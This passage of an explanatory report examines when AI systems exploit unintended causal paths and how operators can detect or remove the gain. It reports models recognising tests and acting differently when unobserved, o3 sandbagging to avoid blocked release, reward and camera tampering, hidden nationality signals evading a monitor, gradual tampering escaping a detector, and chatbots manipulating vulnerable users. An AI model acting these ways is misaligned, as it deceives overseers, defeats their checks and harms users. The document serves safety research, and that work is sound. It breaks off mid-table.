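A system with model A would choose treatment 1, and a system with model B would choose treatment 0. Both models fit the original record perfectly. The causal hierarchy theorem, applied to the system's own model, implies that more records from the same setting would not distinguish between them.

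### How wide the range of possible models is

The operators can use the record alone to find upper and lower limits on the success rate the system predicts for each treatment. When treatment 1 was given, 40% of all patients had Z = 1 and recovered. Fixing Z at 1 changes nothing for these patients, so the system must predict a success rate of at least 0.4 for treatment 1. The other 60% had Z = 0. If treatment 1 worked for all of them once their blood pressure changed, its success rate would be 1.0. By the same reasoning, the rate for treatment 0 must be between 0.2 and 0.8.

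Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two decisions' expected outcomes the system's "preference gap". The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which occurs when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 does as well as possible. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The operators could rule out one treatment only if the smallest gap in favour of the other were above zero. Both gaps are negative, so they can't rule out either treatment.

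Model B reaches the −0.4 limit exactly. In Model A, the gap for treatment 0 is only −0.6, but it would reach −0.8 if treatment 1 also worked for type 2.

Theorem 1 extends this to systems that see some facts about the case, c, before they decide, such as the patient's age. Let z be the value that the shift imposes. The lowest expected outcome for a decision d, and the highest for a decision d*, are

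lowest(d) = m(d) s(d) / (s(d) + u(d))

highest(d*) = (m(d*) s(d*) + u(d*)) / (s(d*) + u(d*))

Operators can rule out d* if and only if lowest(d) − highest(d*) > 0 for some other decision d. The terms all come from the record:

- s(d) is the share of cases, among those where the system chose d, in which Z already had the value z and the facts c were present.
- m(d) is the average outcome in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.
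- u(d) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value, so that the record doesn't show what the shift would do to them.

The extreme values arise when all the unknown cases have the facts c after the shift. These cases then count in the denominator, with an outcome of 0 for d and 1 for d*. In the medical example, the system receives no information before it decides, so both denominators are 1 and the formula gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

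The unknown share matters most. Suppose that 90% of patients had Z = 1 to begin with, and that treatment 0 still worked for 50% of them and treatment 1 for 100%. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 in at most 55% (45% + 10%), so the operators could rule out treatment 0. With these success rates, they can rule it out whenever more than two thirds of patients already have the value that the drug imposes.

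### What narrows and widens the range

Operators can predict more if they have records from several settings. Suppose a shift will hold both blood pressure and diet at set values, and only 20% of patients in the ordinary record already have both values, which leaves the other 80% unknown. If the operators also have records from a setting that fixed blood pressure alone at the same value, and half of those patients already had the diet the shift will set, the unknown share falls to 50%. Bellot and colleagues prove that operators can use the best available record for each decision, and that this gives tighter bounds.

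Vague warnings make the system harder to predict. If it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the lower limit on every preference gap falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the record rules out nothing. Partial information makes the system slightly more predictable. In one version of the example, operators know that 90% of a new, older population has Z = 1, compared with 40% before, but they don't know why. For patients with Z = 1, the lower limits are then −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These limits are cautious, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

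The system may also pursue a goal that only resembles the one in the record. The medical system might have learned its own notion of disease progression and try to improve that instead of the biomarker the operators measure. If at least 90% of the measured successes also count as successes under its notion, the limits widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the operators know nothing about how that notion and the biomarker are related, both limits are −1. This matters for exploitation because operators who log user approval can't assume that their assistant pursues approval.

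Smaller imperfections weaken predictions less. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs to differ from the record by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the limits in their simulation were −0.55 and −0.88. A system that ignores small differences in expected utility is also harder to predict, because operators can rule out a decision only if another has an expected utility that is higher by more than the amount the system ignores.

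### Fairness and harm as the system sees them

Operators may also want to know whether a system takes a harmful or unfair decision knowingly. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of fairness: a decision is fair to people in one group if the expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Suppose a decision turns out well for 70% of the first group. In the system's model, the percentage of those same people for whom it would have turned out well had they belonged to the other group could be anything from 0% to 100%. The difference could therefore be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points.

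This range always includes zero, so operators can never show from behaviour that a decision is unfair under the system's causal model. The range is also always 1 wide, so they can't show that the decision is even roughly fair under that model. The record contains the effects of the system's decisions but not of changing a person's group.

Harm is different because it depends on a comparison between two decisions, and the record covers both. By the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms a person who would have been better off under some default. Suppose the default treatment cures 70% of patients and the system considers one that cures 50%. The switch would harm at least 20% of patients, because the cure rate falls by that much, and at most 50%, because the new treatment cures the other half. A grounded system's own estimate of the share harmed must lie between these figures.

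### Tests that a system can recognise

The theorem can be applied to safety tests, though Bellot and colleagues don't do this, by setting Z to whether the system takes itself to be in a test or in real use. Operators test the system in dangerous situations that seldom arise in real use because they want to know what it would do if those situations were real.

Suppose the system recognises every test and the operators have only test results. Then "real use" never occurs in the record, so every case is unknown, and the expected outcome of each decision in real use could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower limit on the gap between any two decisions is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, so the tests rule out nothing. Strictly, the theorem requires every value of Z to occur at least occasionally, so the bound approaches −1 as real use becomes rarer in the record.

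Adding a little ordinary use hardly changes this. If 5% of the record comes from ordinary use, the lower limit can't rise above −0.90, even if one decision always succeeded in real use and the other always failed. The remaining 95% of cases are test scenarios that never happened for real.

The steering assistant gains nothing by asking people to rephrase hard questions when a test uses a fixed list. In real use, the same request may lead to an easier question and more approval. If the assistant's causal model includes this difference, it could answer the test questions directly and begin steering after its release. Its test results would then match those of an assistant that never steers.

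One model that fits the test record treats tests and real use alike, so the theorem doesn't predict that a system will behave differently after testing. But operators can't tell from the record whether the system has that model.

### How well current models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each of the three companies whose models the paper compared over time, the newest model did best.

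No model was close to perfect, so none fits the extreme case of a system that recognises every test. Six models also mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time, although asking about testing may have encouraged that answer. A model that mistakes real use for a test would presumably behave as it does in tests, which is reassuring if it behaves well there. However, the measurement assumes that models answer honestly.

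Other evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during part of the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part came before any safety training, and the training itself included no alignment tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first reported the rise in September 2025. More recent training runs at OpenAI have also produced more reasoning about grading and oversight.

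The figures for later models don't form a steady trend. According to Forkast, Apollo found statements about being tested in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that Sol may have been less aware of being tested, or its awareness may have become harder to see. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, voiced much more awareness than Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

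A model's written statements are an unreliable guide to what it has recognised. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the model doesn't always say what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that, in six open models, signs in the activations that a model had recognised a test barely predicted what it wrote. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

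### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two 2026 studies that suggest this. Knecht and colleagues found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

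But the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo found that o3's statements such as "this looks like a test of alignment" did influence how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe a test in which o3 learned that a score above some threshold would block its release. Its written awareness of being tested rose during training in this version, where it had something to gain by doing badly on purpose, but not when a score below the threshold would block release.

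Another of their results shows why good behaviour is hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in this stage of training, and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released model, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Later training may have taught the model to act well for the intended reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI is still working on a way to distinguish the two.

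OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A later revision adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and lists evaluation awareness as one reason for caution.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

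The main objection to Bellot and colleagues' theorem is that it considers every possible model, including very odd ones. In model B, for example, treatment 1 works for everyone whose blood pressure is naturally at Z = 1 but for nobody whose blood pressure was set to that level by a drug. This is possible if hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery. If the operators knew that the system assumed no such factors, they could take the rates for patients with Z = 1 directly from the record. Those rates are 100% and 50%, so the system would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that even a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the range.

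Operators could also ask which models are likely instead of which are possible. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues weighted competing theories by how well they explain the data and derived a probability of harm. Bellot and colleagues contrast their own approach with this one and acknowledge that covering every possibility may be a limitation of their results. Real networks have regularities that could justify such weights. For example, the seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello developed very similar features despite their different designs. A system that has behaved well in thousands of varied tests is therefore probably more predictable than the theorem implies.

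It is an empirical question how much more predictable the system becomes, and tests alone can't answer it if the system recognises them. Training may also favour systems that behave differently when they aren't being tested. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that the system can tell are graded, the system loses no reward by behaving differently elsewhere.

In other respects the theorem is too optimistic. It assumes unlimited data, consistent choices and no feedback loops, whereas a chat assistant's answers affect what users ask next. The theorem also does not use what the system says about itself. Operators could ask a language model what it would do in a new setting, but Bellot and colleagues point out that its answer might not match its actions.

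A practical response is to make tests harder to recognise. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Using conversations from another company's model complicates this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test wherever possible.

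Operators can also fill the gap in the record by monitoring real use. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools. In an earlier sample of ChatGPT's replies, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03%, and none of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified its setting as real use.

But a system's behaviour may depend less on whether it is in a test than on whether anyone is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. If Z stands for "unmonitored", the operators' records by definition contain no such cases, however long they watch. The operators can learn how the system behaves in such cases only when it wrongly believes it is unobserved, and they would have to know that it believed this.

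## When does a system gain by exploiting an unintended causal path, and what removes the gain?

Operators can ask what a system stands to gain even if they cannot read its causal model or predict its behaviour from tests. A system gains from an unintended path when its decisions affect a variable that raises its score. Operators can often spot such paths in the design before the system is trained.

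### How to find a control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with a decision and an objective. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. The diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path along the arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the objective.

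Take an invented assistant whose answers can be correct or not, and flattering or not. Both properties affect the chance that a user approves:

approval = 0.4 + 0.3 × correct + 0.25 × flattering

Each property counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. An honest policy never flatters and is right 70% of the time. A flattering policy agrees with users even when they are mistaken, so it is right only 50% of the time.

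| Policy | Accuracy | Approval | Score with the flattery path removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Flattering | 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

If training moves the assistant from honesty to flattery, the figure on the operators' dashboard rises from 61% to 80% while accuracy falls. Even an assistant that always flattered and was never right would score 0.65, more than the honest one.

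Formally, there is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the score, and U(X_d) is the score if X alone responded as though the agent had decided d. The flattering policy scores 0.80. It would score 0.55 if its users felt only as flattered as an honest answer would make them and nothing else changed. Because these scores differ, the assistant has a control incentive on flattery. It also has one on correctness, which is what the operators wanted. The test detects both incentives, and people have to decide which is acceptable.

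Other variables fail the test. A longer answer uses more electricity, but that doesn't affect approval. The question's difficulty affects approval, but an assistant that can only answer can't change it. If the operators let the assistant ask users to rephrase, they add an arrow from the decision to the difficulty, and the diagram then contains the steering assistant's path.

A path makes an incentive possible but not certain, since the effect along it could be zero. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the causal graph too, although parts of it follow from design choices such as what the system is rewarded for. A missing path is more informative, because *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its objective.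 Without that path, the assistant might still flatter people, but only as a side effect.

An incentive is a property of the best policies, which a trained system may never find. A system can come to use an unintended path because it plans to, because selection favored policies that use the path, or because it mistakes a cue for a cause.

### Planning over a learned model

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies tampering in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent can lose at most 0.5 points by taking the detour, and the second box earns it 1. An agent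 that computed the best plan from the rules of this world blocked the camera.

This agent received the rules, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out such rules for itself and then take control of its reward. In their thought experiment, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's experience fits two causal models, one in which the reward depends on the number on the box and one in which it depends on what the camera sees. The models predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, so the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent learns that it only needs to control what the camera sees,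 and it has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away.

The argument assumes that the agent can think of both models, that it considers the test worthwhile despite its small downside, and that nothing in its training strongly favours the intended model. It also assumes that a capable enough agent could prevent people from interfering. The most disputed assumption is that the agent wants whatever variable best explains its past rewards. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward changes a system's weights in training, and that the trained system need not seek it. An agent that never blocked the camera during training may just have learned to push boxes into holes.

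The theorems of Richens and Everitt support the assumption that a robust agent would know about the camera. They don't settle this dispute, because they don't support any claim about which objective the agent would use that knowledge to pursue.

### Selection without planning

A learner may also come to use a causal path that it doesn't represent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change their own future data. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable. A learner that counts only its immediate results should have no reason to use the second method, because changing readers improves its accuracy only later.

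They tested this with a game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect, even though permanent defection earns −0.5 per round and permanent cooperation earns 0. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions, which is the behavior that designers of a short-sighted learner want to rule out.

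Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Learners that happened to keep cooperating earned more, so the selection step copied them, even though none of them was planning ahead.

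Some learners failed even without this step. In 3 of 5 runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner confusing correlation with cause. Because the learner tends to repeat its actions, its experience is mostly of cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, and defection following defection, which earns −0.5. This makes cooperation look better than it is in any single round. An accurate long-term planner would also cooperate, but this learner did so because of an error about causes.

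In another of their tests, a learner only made predictions. In each round it guessed two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in this round but removes all the uncertainty about the other number in the next. Ordinary learners guessed zero, while those under population-based training often guessed above 0.5.

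Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which recommendations change readers. Population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra drift occurred only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had one type of reader left. Because the effect on readers was built in, the simulation shows how selection amplifies it but not how large it is in real people.

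Companies use similar selection when they release several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results. If one version of an assistant happens to ask users to rephrase their questions slightly more often, and this raises approval, the company will keep that version. Repeating the process could produce an assistant that steers users but has no internal plan to find, because the company's own choices selected for the steering.

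### Cues mistaken for causes

In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described "causal confusion" in systems that learn by imitating people. Suppose a network learns to drive from videos in which a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for several moments, so the light predicts braking well, and the network may learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the network may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

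The network gains nothing from this mistake, but anyone who can switch on the light can stop the car. The hospital watermarks on X-rays can be exploited in the same way.

In this case the unintended path leads into the decision, so the test for control incentives doesn't apply. Everitt and colleagues have a companion test for "response incentives", which identifies the variables that an optimal decision would respond to. In one of their examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school people attend, that the school affects their grades, and that gender doesn't. The system therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even though race isn't one of its inputs, but no incentive to respond to gender. The university can remove the incentive by hiding the school from the system, but this makes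 its predictions less accurate.

### Cutting the path out of the objective

The last column of the flattery table scores each policy as if nobody had felt flattered. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. The method applies to what they call "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome would be good and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The training program scores each action by its effect on the objective along all paths except those through the delicate variable. To do this, it sets that variable to the value it would have had under some default action.

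One of the test worlds has an ice cream at the end of two routes. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed put, so it sees no value in the short route and takes the long one. In another version, the agent sometimes acts at random and may knock the person into the river by accident. If that happens, it takes the short route, because it responds to where the person is even though it never pushes them in order to clear the way.

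Several earlier proposals are special cases. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, so that changing those preferences brings no extra reward. Another proposal has a planner judge all possible futures by its current reward function, which removes the gain from rewriting that function. The planner can still gain by tampering with the function's inputs, for example by blocking the camera that the function uses to count boxes.

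Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. Three versions of it slowed the drift in readers' preferences by similar amounts. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift didn't stop, because readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

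The main objection is that the method removes the reason to influence a variable without preventing the influence. It is safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, although a single example can disprove it. In the flattery example, honesty scores higher under the corrected objective only because flattery reduces accuracy. Two equally accurate assistants would score the same even if one of them flattered everybody.

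The method also requires the designer to supply a causal graph and decide which variables are delicate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't measure most of the effects the method needs. An experiment that measured them would have to let an action change the world as usual while people's preferences developed as if the agent had done something else. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

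Moderate errors in the estimates may not matter. If the operators of the flattering assistant subtract an estimated flattery effect from its approval score, any estimate above 0.19 makes honesty the better policy, although the true effect is 0.25. Omitting a path from the causal graph is a more serious error. Suppose approval also rises by 0.15 when the assistant sounds certain, and the operators' graph leaves this out. An assistant that bluffs and is right 60% of the time scores 0.4 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.73, even after the operators have removed flattery from the objective. The honest assistant scores only 0.61, so a system that knows about this path still gains by using it.

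### Asking about an action the system didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposed a remedy that requires less knowledge of the graph. In ordinary training, an action that corrupts the feedback also receives the corrupted feedback. The proposed method breaks this link by drawing two actions independently from the system's policy at each step. The system carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and training strengthens or weakens only the rated action.

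For example, suppose a system can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Now suppose the system chooses each half the time, and the action the supervisor rates is decoupled from the action the system takes. Half of all ratings then have 10 added, regardless of which action is being rated. On average, working receives 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering receives 0 + 5 = 5, so training favours working.

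The general proof rests on the same idea. If k is the rated action, δ(k) its true approval and c the corruption, a standard training method changes the weights on average in proportion to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

∇log π(k) is the direction to change the weights to make k more likely. Its average over the actions the policy might choose is always zero, so the corruption cancels out. The sum splits this way only because c doesn't depend on k.

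Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks encodes the rating. An agent can change its rating by pushing a block:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
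| Short-sighted approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that nobody can corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from disturbing them. Much of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, before any decoupling. Each method's result is an average of only two runs, and the supervisor was a program that already had access to the long-term value of every action.

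The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

If corruption changes all ratings equally, decoupling removes the gain even from a path that no person knows about, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways a system could tamper. Uesato and colleagues point out that many realistic kinds of corruption don't change all ratings equally. If an assistant's flattery puts a user in a generous mood, she rates any answer higher, and decoupling cancels this effect. But if months of flattery teach her to prefer flattering answers, only those answers get higher ratings, and decoupling doesn't cancel the effect. It also doesn't help when the answer she is rating is itself flattering, because that answer influences her directly, even though the assistant never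 gave it to anyone else.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Decoupling removes a gain that arrives with the next rating. But a system can also take an innocent-looking action now in order to earn a reward many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

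immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that seem sensible to the overseer. In terms of causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has control incentives on the current state, reward and approval, and none on later states and rewards.

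Suppose each turn of a conversation is a step. Ordinary training rewards the steering assistant for asking a user to rephrase, because the easier question brings approval on the next turn. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on how the overseer rates it at the time. An overseer who sees no point in the request gives it a low score, even without realising that it was a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that assessed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

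With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text. A Welsh applicant spent nearly all of her income, yet the rewritten text described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new text included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Across the applications, changing the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but had no effect on that of the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

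In a coding experiment, the model wrote its own test cases and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but trivial. It got a higher measured score than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. The hidden signals returned in another version of the loan test, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the rewritten text received approval if that decision was right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer and never on how it turns out. Even an overseer who relies on a prediction market could end up approving a hidden signal, because traders might notice it and predict a high reward.

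MONA's drawback is that a system trained with it can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and proved brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that current systems didn't need MONA and that better monitoring should come first.

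MONA also doesn't prevent exploitation within a single step. The flattering assistant earns its 0.80 on the same turn that it flatters, so MONA would not change that reward. Richard Ngo raised a different objection in 2020, that a system might learn to pursue long-term aims despite short-sighted training. MONA removes the reward for multi-step tricks, but a system that had acquired a long-term aim elsewhere could still use them.

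The only recent test is a small one, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which replaced the perfect approval signal in the grid world with one learned from examples. In the original researchers' released data, agents tampered in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and 0% under MONA, and the MONA agents did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never tampered either, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Heath says an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show whether an imperfect overseer can train a useful system without bringing the tampering back.

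MONA doesn't require the designer to supply much of a causal graph. A system may know of a path that nobody else has thought of, but it gains nothing from that path if it runs through later steps. The designer must still choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and make sure that approval doesn't depend on outcomes. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the designer must also avoid selecting systems by their long-term results, because their learners were also short-sighted until selection undid this. For example, a company that trained several MONA assistants and kept the one with the best results after a month would be rewarding long-term effects again.

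### Predictors without goals

A more radical remedy is to build a system that doesn't pursue outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that could assist researchers or act as a guardrail for AI agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads this work and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then trains the models to act more like agents. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that this gives them drives that nobody designed and that patches can't reliably suppress. To avoid this, the core of a Scientist AI would learn only to estimate whether statements are true. LawZero leaves the question of whether the design works in practice to a later post.

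A predictor can gain by changing the world if people act on its predictions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses this incentive in question-answering systems. Suppose a system has to give the probability that a bank will fail. If it answers 10%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it answers 95%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 95%. Both answers are accurate once people have read them, but the average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. A system trained to minimise this error therefore does better by answering 95%, which makes the bank likely to fail.

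Training only on fixed records of the past removes the path, because the system's answers can't affect those records. The path returns if operators keep training the system on events that its answers influenced. Krueger and colleagues' number-guessing learner had no goal beyond accurate predictions, yet selection led it to make bad guesses that made its later task easier. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and a colleague proposed that operators withhold some answers from everyone and train the system only on how those answers score. The system then learns nothing from the cases where people used its answers.

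A Scientist AI would learn its own causal model, so its designers wouldn't need to give it a causal graph. But they would have to notice that its answers can influence what it is predicting. If used as a guardrail, it would also need to have learned every harmful path that the agent it guards has learned. If the agent has learned one that the Scientist AI hasn't, the Scientist AI will rate an action that uses that path as safe, and the agent will still gain from it.

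David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should be able to check the causal model itself. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", combines an explicit model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves a limit on how likely a system's plan is to cause one. It relies more on the designer's causal graph than any of the other remedies do, because the proof applies only to the model. Checking a model of a grid world is easy, but nobody has a comparable model of how people respond to advice.

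A valid proof can be worthless if the world model behind it omits a causal path. Suppose the designers of Camera Dropbox wrote a world model in which the camera always sees the hole. The verifier could then prove that no plan puts more than one box into the hole. An agent that had learned that a box can block the camera could submit a plan to push one box in front of the camera and two more into the hole, and the verifier would approve the plan.

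## Has exploitation gone unnoticed in practice?

AI systems have exploited unintended causal paths without their operators noticing. Twice in 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to act by themselves) run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents, and nearly eight weeks to discover the one at an Australian government portal. In both cases, OpenAI already had the evidence in its records. Nobody has shown that either incident depended on an internal causal model that people could not read.

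Experiments show more clearly how exploitation can escape notice, because the researchers decide what a system can gain and know what to look for. They can check whether the usual tests would have caught the exploitation.

### Picking out the users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on approval from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. In each round, the model answered users, a second language model rated the answers as those users would, and training made answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely.

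They built four kinds of scenario, each with an unintended path to approval:

| Scenario | What wins approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to keep up a harmful habit | Supporting the habit | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
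| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it, which improves later ratings | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

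Williams and colleagues changed the therapy scenario so that only some users, rather than all of them, rewarded bad answers. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The notes made the two groups easy to tell apart, but the researchers report that the result also held when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

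A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is worth targeting. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users can be swayed, and these 20 approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 30% of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 10% of the time and good advice 80% of the time.

| Policy | Approvals from the 20 | Approvals from the 980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
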